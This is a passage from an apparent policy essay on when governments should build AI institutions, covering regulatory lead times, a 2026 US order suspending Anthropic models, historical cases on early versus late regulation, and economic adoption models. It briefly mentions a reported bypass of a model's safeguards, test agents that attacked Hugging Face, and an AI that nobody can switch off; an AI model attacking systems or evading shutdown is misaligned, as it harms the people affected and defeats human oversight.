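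Effective inspection took even longer. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had joined the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. Routine inspections had focused on the nuclear material that countries declared. In 1997, the agency approved a stronger model agreement that made it easier for inspectors to look for undeclared activity.

These 52 years are a poor guide for AI, because hostility between the superpowers caused much of the delay. Once they were willing to cooperate, it took less than four years from Eisenhower's speech to set up the agency. Countries also acted fairly quickly on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreeing on a framework treaty in 1985 and bringing the Montreal Protocol's binding limits into force in January 1989. How long an international institution takes to build therefore depends mostly on when the main powers want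 it. A government that starts early can prepare technical verification methods, but it can't count on agreement by any particular date.

Domestic agencies can be slow even without opposition on that scale. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 16 rules from four federal agencies. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it examined 58 workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued since 1981. Those took more than seven years on average, and between 15 months and 19 years each.

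Neither group is a random sample of federal rules, and workplace safety standards face unusually heavy demands for evidence. But in both reviews the agencies already existed and had legal authority to write the rules. If Congress took two years to pass an AI law and an agency took another four to write the main rule under it, the process would take six years, slightly longer than the EU needed to get its powers over general-purpose models. Agencies can sometimes skip the normal process in an emergency, but a court may strike down the result, as one did with the workplace safety agency's 1983 emergency standard for asbestos.

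### The order of 12 June

The best evidence against long lead times is a US government order to Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was shutting off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented".

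If a government can stop the world's most advanced model in hours, Hanson might reasonably ask why it should spend years preparing. With so little lead time needed, the government would lose almost nothing by waiting until a danger is clear.

The short lead time depended on conditions that may not hold again. The government already had legal powers over exports. Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled and could switch them off, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded the models. Anthropic also obeyed the order, even though it disagreed with it. The order only restricted who could use the models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later were part of OpenAI's own tests, so suspending customers' access would not have stopped them.

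Deciding whether to lift the order took much longer than imposing it. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company argued that other public models could find the same software flaws. After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

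Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". An executive order earlier in June had called for standard tests of new models' security risks, but officials had until August to produce them, so they had stopped a model before they had an agreed way to judge it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable, but it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

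The episode shows that a state can act quickly, but not that it can act well. If the danger was real, the order came too late, because the model had already been available for three days. If the danger was minor, as Anthropic maintains, hundreds of millions of people lost a product for 18 days because of a mistake. Officials with agreed tests and experienced staff could have found out which was true sooner, perhaps before the release. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Setting up such a process takes longer than issuing an order.

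Blunt action can also be useful. Stopping everyone's access to a model for 18 days could do far more good than harm if the model was about to help thousands of criminals attack hospitals. A government with both this power and a competent testing body could use the power as a stopgap while the testers worked.

### When experts expect governments to restrict a release

The LEAP panel's ninth survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

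The Forecasting Research Institute explained that the June order would not have settled the question because it came after the models' release. Late that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. That is closer to what the question describes, though the government did not order it. These events would probably lead the panel to expect a restriction sooner.

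Panelists who expected an early restriction cited the EU's new powers and Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Mythos model. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI instead of its release. The 50% therefore depends on whether governments will need and want to act, as well as whether they can. It doesn't measure the quality of the restriction, since a hasty ban would count the same as a decision based on months of testing.

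We also can't multiply the panel's figure by the chance of early AGI to get the chance that governments will be caught unprepared, because rapid progress would make both AGI and restrictions more likely to come soon. But a government that restricts a release in 2029 would still need to have started building its testing body well before then to judge the model competently.

### A range for each kind of measure

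Past cases suggest that some measures take much longer to set up than others. The ranges below count from a serious decision to act. They are rough judgements, most of them based on one or two cases, and the last column is the least certain because the European and Californian laws have not yet been fully tested.

| Measure | Until officials can use it | Until it works competently |
|---|---|---|
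| Emergency order under existing powers | Hours to days | Weeks, if expert testers already exist |
| Voluntary testing body | About 6 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Disclosure and reporting law | 1.5 to 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Binding rule from an existing US agency | Usually 4 to 7 years | At least a year more |
| Broad new law with its own enforcer | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 8 years |
| International body with inspectors | 4 to 12 years once governments are willing | Possibly decades |

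The claim that institutions take years to build is therefore true of most binding rules, exaggerated for a testing body and false for an emergency order. These times could also fall if a shocking incident persuaded legislators to move faster, or if AI helped officials draft rules and examine evidence. But the EU had a large staff, broad political support and plenty of public interest in AI, so a legislature that plans to be much quicker should be able to explain how.

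According to the curve fitted to the panel's answers, a three-year delay would raise the chance that AGI arrives before a measure is ready. For a testing body that takes 18 months to become competent, the chance rises by about 1.5 percentage points. For a broad law that takes seven years, it rises by about six points, from 5% to 11%. If AGI comes twice as fast as the experts expect, the increases are about nine points for the testing body and 13 for the law. On these forecasts, delay adds the most risk for the slowest measures, which counts against building capacity now and leaving all the work on binding rules until later.

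Someone who expects AGI very soon should reach a different conclusion. If the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reported in March is right, a broad law begun today would probably come too late, but a testing body, which would be ready by mid-2028, would probably be in time. If the November figures from Kokotajlo's group are right, even the testing body might come too late.

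## Whether early rules can be undone, and what they cost

A government that wants an institution ready for early AGI has to start before it knows much about what it will regulate. People who cite early AGI to answer the premature-regulation argument accept this risk because they assume that legislators can correct a rule they passed too early, while a rule that comes too late can't repair the harm it failed to prevent. Ball worries that path dependence will keep legislators from correcting early rules. Historical evidence bears on both assumptions, though people have usually picked cases to support one side.

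### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the favourite example of people who think early rules do lasting damage. Even Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare for AI, think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear plants would have prevented. The example counts against early AI rules only if regulation was the main obstacle to those plants and came too soon, and both points are doubtful.

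American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database that recorded these costs lists several causes, including the rapid growth of safety rules, redesign during construction and low morale among workers.

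To separate the causes, the researchers studied one part of the plant, the airtight steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and similar checks that slowed work on site, and another 30% to research and development, including a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. That leaves about 40% for other declines in productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

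The 30% figure is regulation's share of the rise in the containment building's cost, not in the cost of nuclear power as a whole. The building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The 30% may also be too low, because the researchers counted some of the regulator's paperwork requirements under research and development, and the new design also had safety aims.

Advocates of nuclear power disagree about how much to blame the rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* puts the blame on regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more cautious. It says that changing standards sometimes forced companies to rebuild parts of unfinished plants, but that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of bad management and design decisions. It also says that nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.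 Some of those rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

Estimates of the deaths depend on assumptions about how nuclear power would otherwise have grown. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, calculate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020 if the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not halted the growth of nuclear power. They add about 200 reactors and assume that continued research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. Nuclear plants would then have supplied about 94% of American electricity, compared with 18% in reality.

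A simpler comparison gives a much smaller number than Poberejsky and Gex's total, which works out at about 55,000 a year. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005, air pollution would have killed thousands more people a year.

The economists Makarin, Qian and Wang blame a different accident, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their estimate that it led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide and the loss of 318 million years of life in democracies, including 141 million in the United States. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), they argue that fossil fuel companies and coal miners used the disaster to lobby against new plants. An earlier paper, *The Political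 Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, adds that delays in building new plants kept older, less safe ones running longer.

These studies disagree about which accident stopped American reactor construction, and neither separates the effect of safety rules from that of public fear, lobbying and weak demand for electricity. About 40% of reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The death tolls show how many lives a country can lose by giving up a useful technology, but they don't measure the harm done by regulation.

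The most expensive nuclear rules came when dozens of plants were already running, so they weren't premature in the way that AI rules might be. Much of the damage to the industry came from the reaction to the accident at Three Mile Island. People living nearby received on average less extra radiation than they normally receive in two days, and the official report found no injuries. Yet by Poberejsky and Gex's account, the United States licensed no new plants for the next 30 years. Winter and Bullock warn that unprepared governments may regulate harshly after a shock, and this history fits their warning at least as well as it fits the case for waiting.

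The United States is now loosening its nuclear rules, but slowly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. The commission made its first major change to the reactor rules under that order 17 months later (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Companies can now support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still show that their own plant is safe.

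The NRC has proposed larger changes. Sonal Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the commission also wants to drop a 50-year-old principle that operators must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the legal dose limits unchanged.

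Even if these reforms work, they will only help plants that companies build from now on. They can't bring back the people who have already died from coal smoke or the decades of lost engineering experience. Repealing a rule doesn't recover what the country lost while the rule was in force, so the harm from an early mistake can be as permanent as the harm from a late one.

### A law for digital tape

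Winter and Bullock's example of a failed early rule, the Audio Home Recording Act, did much less damage. In the 1980s, electronics companies introduced recorders that could make perfect digital copies of music, and record companies feared that people would stop buying albums. The two industries made a deal in 1991, and Congress enacted it the next year. A federal appeals court described the terms in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc.* (D.C. Cir. 2020). Manufacturers had to pay royalties on digital recorders and blank media and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, copyright owners could no longer sue them or their customers over home copying.

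Winter and Bullock blame the law's failure on the personal computer, which Congress deliberately left out after consulting the computer industry. The industry would have fought a bill that covered computers. The law covers a device only if its recording function is mainly for copying music, and only if it copies from something that holds "only sounds". This excludes a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs and documents.

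Record companies tried to get around this in the late 1990s by suing the maker of the Rio, a portable player that loaded music files from a computer. The Ninth Circuit rejected their argument in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999). The court accepted that anyone might escape the law by passing music through a computer, but said that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. The case is therefore weaker evidence that legislators can't foresee technology than Winter and Bullock suggest. It is better evidence that an industry with enough influence can get itself exempted, which is also a danger for AI rules.

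The royalties were always small. They totaled about $518,000 in 1993, when few Americans wanted digital tape recorders, according to Hull (2002) in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*. A study for the music industry in the early 1980s had estimated the industry's losses from home taping at $2.85 billion a year. Royalties rose to $5.4 million in 2000 as people bought CD recorders, and Hull concluded that the law was "alive and well". They fell to $3.7 million in 2001, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*. The Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that by 2016 the royalties no longer covered the cost of managing and distributing them.

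Congress has not repealed the law, however. In 2014 an organisation that collects the royalties sued General Motors, Ford and other companies because their in-car systems copied CDs onto hard drives. In 2020, 28 years after the law passed, the D.C. Circuit rejected those claims because the drives held more than sounds. The U.S. Copyright Office's *DART* page still lists the duties to file quarterly accounts and pay royalties. The burden was probably too small for most companies to campaign against, while the people receiving the royalties had a reason to defend the law.

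The law also did some good. Before the two industries began to negotiate, the threat of lawsuits had kept digital tape recorders out of American shops, and the final deal protected people who copied music at home. The law did little harm because its definitions were narrow. Broader definitions, written to keep up with technology, might have required copy controls and a royalty on every personal computer. Winter and Bullock's advice to let agencies update the definitions in AI laws carries the same risk.

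### AI rules that governments soon loosened

Governments have undone some AI rules much faster. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which led to the proposed reporting rule for AI developers. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need a vote in Congress or a new agency study.

Days after the order, the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. The Trump administration kept it, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institute outlasted the reporting requirement, perhaps because officials of both parties could use its expertise and it placed no duties on companies.

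This case is only limited reassurance for people who favour early action, because a president can remove a good rule in a day as easily as a bad one. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, federal officials might have wanted the regular reports that the earlier administration had planned to collect.

The EU also changed course quickly, although it had to amend a law. Fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and lawmakers agreed to a delay before those rules had begun to apply.

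Postponing a rule is easier than most ways of correcting it. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, no official was yet enforcing them and no court had interpreted them. The amendment delayed the rules but kept the Act's basic structure, so it didn't address the objection that the EU is regulating the wrong things. Companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money earlier than they needed to.

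Both reversals came when governments wanted to help their AI industries grow. They don't show that a government could loosen a mistaken rule as easily after an AI disaster, when voters would be afraid and politicians would not want to look careless. Nuclear regulation suggests that loosening a rule in those conditions could take decades.

### Harm that late rules could not repair

The history of leaded petrol shows that delaying regulation can do harm. In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the compound. At a government conference in 1925, doctors and scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee then found no good grounds for a ban but asked the government to keep studying the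 danger. Instead, scientists funded by industry did most of the research for the next four decades.

The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The restrictions therefore worked well, but they could not reverse the harm already done to people exposed as children.

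The case of leaded gasoline supports building public research capacity more clearly than it supports an early ban. In 1925 the evidence on whether the exhaust was harmful was incomplete, and a public laboratory with its own funding could have settled the question decades sooner. The comparison with AGI is imperfect, because lead was a known poison and the product was already on sale. The warnings of 1925 are more like today's warnings about AI that can hack hospitals than warnings about a superintelligence that nobody has built.

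The harm from regulating social media late is harder to measure. Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 or over in 2006. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage depression between those dates was caused by social media. If the effect is large, the delay harmed a generation of teenagers, but if it is small, Australia's law may be a mistake.

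The evidence of harm is clearer in Myanmar. In 2018 UN investigators said social media had played a "determining role" in spreading hatred there, after the army's attacks had driven about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. An earlier law might not have prevented this, since American and European regulators were paying little attention to Myanmar, and its own government was unlikely to protect the Rohingya.

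Social media also complicates Winter and Bullock's praise for the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet. Part of that approach was a 1996 law, passed before the large social networks existed, that protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress narrowed this protection only slightly over the next 25 years, and by then some of the world's richest companies depended on it. An early decision not to regulate can therefore create path dependence too.

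None of these cases shows how often early or late rules go wrong. People remember leaded petrol because the warnings were right and nuclear power because the losses were large. A fair test would start with a list of warnings and count how many proved correct. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) comes closer to this than most. It reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four clear false alarms. But in many of the others, the science was still unsettled or governments had never acted on the warning, and most of the cases concerned health and the environment. The result gives reason to doubt that false alarms are common in those fields, but it is weak evidence about AGI.

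### What a false alarm costs

A warning about early AGI can do harm even if it never leads to a law. In Forethought's essay, Ord expects some people to lose credibility in 2027 because of the publicity around the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI has still not transformed the world by 2035, he thinks the people working to prevent a catastrophe may have lost much of their influence. He advises them to be more careful about saying things that would discredit them if AGI comes late.

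A forecaster who gave AGI only a small chance of arriving by a certain year should lose little credibility if it doesn't. Suppose you think a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and the sceptic gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive by then, your confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.98), or about 34%. If the forecaster had said 10%, it should fall only to about 48%. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast was close to 50%, so they should lose much more credibility than someone who said 10% if AGI doesn't arrive in time.

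Precautions that later look unnecessary can make the public less likely to trust later warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many researchers had mocked the original decision, and sceptics still bring it up when a company says a model is too dangerous to release. Nobody has measured how much such episodes reduce trust.

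Successful preparation can also look like a false alarm. If a government helps hospitals repair their software and no serious attack follows, voters may decide the danger was never real. A testing body is less exposed to this problem than an emergency programme because it can publish useful results about current models every year, so its supporters can justify its budget without naming a date for AGI.

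Political capital is also hard to recover. Officials spent more than a year on the reporting rule that followed Executive Order 14110 before the government abandoned it. Campaigners could reasonably conclude that they should have saved their effort for a law that would last longer.

But an early attempt at regulation doesn't always prevent a better one. Congress returned to digital copying in 1998, six years after the Audio Home Recording Act, with a much broader law against breaking copy protection. California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. In both cases, powerful groups still cared about the problem, and legislators had learned from the first attempt where opposition would come from. A weak AI law is more likely to prevent a stronger one if it persuades voters that politicians have dealt with the danger.

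### Which measures are easy to reverse

How hard a measure is to undo depends on who has the power to remove it, who benefits from keeping it and how long it has been in force. The table applies these cases to the main proposals for AI. The licensing entry relies heavily on the example of nuclear power, which may be an extreme case.

| Measure | What it takes to undo it | What a government can't recover |
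|---|---|---|
| Executive order | One signature | Little, if the order was brief |
| Law that does not yet apply | An amendment, possibly within a year | Money that companies spent preparing |
| Testing body without legal powers | A budget cut | Past salaries, and the team's expertise if a later government needs it |
| Reporting duty | Usually a new law | The cost of past reports |
| Payment or legal protection for a particular group | A new law, against that group's opposition | Investments that people made because of it |
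| Licensing system | Years of new laws and rules | Products and research that companies gave up |

Testing bodies and reporting duties are therefore the safest measures to adopt early, although a hostile government could easily remove them. Ball's worry is most justified for licensing. A mistaken licensing system could delay medical advances as well as dangerous models, and repealing it would not give patients back the years they lost. Leaving AI unregulated can also have permanent effects, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

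A legislature can make a restrictive rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date. The rule then lapses after, say, three years unless legislators vote to renew it, so its supporters have to persuade the legislature again. An expiry clause in the Audio Home Recording Act would have forced Congress to reconsider the royalties before they shrank to almost nothing. For AI, one risk of this method is that a good rule could lapse during a political dispute just as the danger it covers is growing.

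## Weighing the two errors

A government that prepares for AGI too early spends money it could have used elsewhere and may write a bad regulation, while one that prepares too late may face AGI with nothing ready. Tokson's maximin rule gives an answer without using probabilities, but anyone who gives the forecasts some weight can compare the two errors.

### What an early start gains

Starting now protects the public against only part of the chance that AGI arrives within ten years. If an institution takes five years to build and a government can start in 2026 or in 2031, the earlier start helps only if AGI arrives between 2031 and 2036.

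By the formula given earlier, the gain in probability is *F(L + d)* − *F(L)*, where *L* is the lead time and *d* the delay, both in years. Let *A* be the extra cost of starting *d* years sooner, which the government pays whenever AGI arrives. Let *H* be the harm that the institution would prevent if AGI arrived in the years when only an early start would have it ready. Starting now is worthwhile if

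[*F(L + d)* − *F(L)*] × *H* > *A*

The curve fitted earlier to the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives AGI about a 2% chance of arriving within five years and 11% within ten. The difference is about 9 percentage points, so regulating early is justified only if being late is at least about 11 times as bad as being early. Ord's forecast, from the Forethought essay, gives transformative AI a 20% chance within five years and, by interpolation, about 44% within ten. That difference is about 24 points, so being late would have to be only about four times as bad.

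The table repeats the calculation for a five-year delay and three lead times. It adds the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reported in March. The figures are illustrative because they are partly interpolated and the forecasters' definitions differ.

| Lead time | Expert panel's curve | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 points (15 times) | 26 points (4 times) | 37 points (3 times) |
| 5 years | 9 points (11 times) | 24 points (4 times) | 26 points (4 times) |
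| 10 years | 11 points (9 times) | 10 points (10 times) | 7 points (14 times) |

A longer lead time can weaken the case for starting now. On Ord's curve, 44% of the probability falls before a ten-year project begun today would finish, too soon for an early start to make a difference. Kokotajlo expects AGI soonest of the three, and so has the weakest reason to begin a ten-year project. On the panel's curve, a longer lead time strengthens the case, because the curve peaks about 12 years from now and the years in which an early start would matter move closer to that peak.

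Ord and the panel differ by a factor of four on the chance of AGI within ten years, but they give nearly the same answer about a ten-year project. Ord's answer is somewhat fragile because he gives no figure between his median of 2038 and the far end of his range, a century away. A smoother curve through his points would raise his answer from 10 to 12 or slightly more.

*H* is only the harm the institution would prevent, which may be a small part of the harm AGI does. If a ready institution has a one in four chance of preventing a disaster, the disaster must be four times as costly to justify the same spending as it would if prevention were certain. A testing body that costs $100 million a year would cost $500 million to run for five extra years. That is worth paying to prevent a disaster costing at least about $22 billion on the panel's curve, or about $8 billion on Ord's. A licensing system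 that cost the economy $50 billion a year over the same five years would have to prevent a disaster costing about $11 trillion on the panel's curve, or $4 trillion on Ord's. Someone who thinks AGI could kill billions of people will find even the largest of these figures small, while someone who expects at worst a series of damaging cyberattacks could support the testing body and reject the licences.

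The risk from short delays adds up. On the panel's curve, putting off a five-year project from 2026 to 2027 adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives first. If the legislature postpones it again each year, the yearly increase grows to more than two points, and five postponements add about nine points in total.

### Better rules and partial readiness

The calculation leaves out what a legislature might learn by waiting. Suppose a rule written now has a 60% chance of suiting the AI that eventually arrives, and takes five years to bring into force. On the panel's curve, it has a 98% chance of being in force before AGI arrives, so the chance of having a suitable rule in time is about 59%. If the legislature starts five years later, the chance of having a rule in force in time falls to 89%. Waiting is still better if the later rule has more than about a 66% chance of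 being suitable.

That is a small improvement to expect from five years' experience with a technology that changes this fast. On Ord's curve, the later rule would need an 85% chance of fitting, which is much harder to achieve. A supporter of restrictive rules who relies on the expert panel's dates therefore has to show that legislators would learn very little by waiting, or that they could revise an early rule as they learned. If revision is easy, starting early loses nothing, because the legislature can improve the rule later. The history of nuclear regulation suggests that nobody should count on a licensing system being easy to revise.

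The calculation also treats an institution as useless until it is complete, but a testing body with half its staff can test some models. If usefulness instead grows steadily from nothing to full strength over the five years, the early start does some good even if AGI arrives in 2029, but a late start also does some good by 2034. On Ord's curve these effects roughly cancel, and the gain stays at about 25 points. On the panel's curve the gain falls from nine points to about six, because the panel thinks AGI is unlikely in the years that now count for more. Partial readiness works much like a shorter lead time, so it strengthens the case for an early start only if a forecaster puts a lot of probability on the next few years.

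### Harm before AGI

An institution built for AGI may also be useful before AGI exists. In its ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Members of the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if the event happens, there is a one in four chance it comes by 2031 and an even chance it comes by 2035.

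Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. Having an institution ready in 2031 instead of 2035 would cover about 15 more percentage points of risk. The panel's curve gives AGI about a 7% chance of arriving in those four years. If we accept the panel's figures, AGI is therefore not the most likely reason to regret a late start, though it may be the most serious.

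Panelists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A body that tests models for hacking ability would help with cyberattacks, but it would do less about a faulty control system at a power station, which is a job for existing power station regulators.

The survey also covered a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves.

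| Progress in AI by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the extra eight percentage points by 2100 amount to at least 64 million expected deaths. If AGI in the 2030s carried a similar danger and a ready institution removed one hundredth of it, the institution would save 640,000 lives in expectation. Raising the chance of having it ready by nine percentage points would then save about 58,000. Narayanan and Kapoor trust this kind of estimate least. If these estimates are a hundred times too high, the figure is still about 580 lives, which could justify five years of salaries but not a policy that holds back medical research.

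Panelists disagreed about how much warnings would help a government. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of the population. If they are right, acting late would do less harm than the table suggests, because a government that had waited could still act after a smaller disaster.

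### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Economists have studied the closely related choice of how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden flaw. If the flaw appears, it does damage in every industry that uses the new technology, and some of those industries can't switch back. The damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

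Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely to exist. In their example, society begins with a 20% belief in the flaw, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the belief after *t* quiet years is

0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) / (0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) + 0.8)

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. An industry should switch once its extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the flaw exists, times the chance that it appears this year, times the chance that the industry gets stuck with it, times the lasting damage if it does.

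Adoption should then be very slow at first and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, that half of the industries couldn't switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years, and by their formula only about 3% of industries use the new technology after 20 years.

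If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The better technology spreads more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less. This result holds only if the damage outweighs what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

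Companies left alone adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the uses most dangerous for society are the most profitable. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each industry. If it can't, it can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

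The mathematics works only if the new technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which society discounts the future, which is 4% a year in the example. An intelligence explosion of the kind that Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss would probably exceed that limit. The model also concerns the use of a finished technology, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions and note that faster adoption can be right if regulation is able to prevent misuse.

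Their most questionable assumption is that society learns about the flaw at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that society discovers harms through use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. Its expected value in one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05, so a government that couldn't learn from using it would reject it. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and that the government could then withdraw the AI. Trying it would bring an expected loss of 0.05 now and a 65% chance of a safe benefit of 1 later. If a later benefit counts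 for 90% of a present one, the trial's expected value is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.54.

If nobody can withdraw AI once people use it, full adoption is worth about −0.1, but a limited trial still makes sense. In Gans's model, using AI in 46% of the economy gives a 46% chance of discovering any harm, and with these numbers that is the best level of adoption, worth about 0.09. Waiting for results from a laboratory with the same chance of finding the harm would be worth much more, about 0.24, because the public would not be exposed in the meantime.

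Gans compares each case with a world where nobody learns anything before the second period. A government is optimistic here if it would adopt AI on present evidence and pessimistic if it would not.

| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, often faster if pessimistic |
| Through laboratory tests | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

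Laboratories can't find every harm because, as Gans points out, they are poor at predicting how people will change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have much broader effects once everyone uses it. For harms like that, Hanson's advice to deal with problems as they appear has a respectable economic basis.

Learning through use works only if society can survive and recognise the harm that results. Gans has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he separates from the catastrophes that people associate with AGI. If the first clear evidence that an AI is out of control is that nobody can switch it off, the government learns this too late to act on it. His argument therefore applies much better to the release of an improved office assistant than to the first system able to automate AI research.

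### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) combines learning with disagreement. In its model, a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its AI will do to people who don't use it. The developer also counts only a fraction of that harm, because most of it falls on others.

Economists usually recommend making a company pay for the damage it causes. Suppose an AI product is worth $100 to each user, and the regulator expects it to do $120 of harm to other people per user. If the developer expects only $20 of harm, it expects to pay only $20, so it releases the product. Liability does little to deter a developer that sincerely expects little harm, and even less if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, since a bankrupt company can't pay.

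The regulator could tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That can stop a bad release, but it is a clumsy way to control how widely a developer tests the product beforehand. Developers with different beliefs will respond to the same tax by testing on different numbers of people. To set the right tax for each developer, the regulator would have to know what that developer believed, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate their pessimism to get a lower rate.

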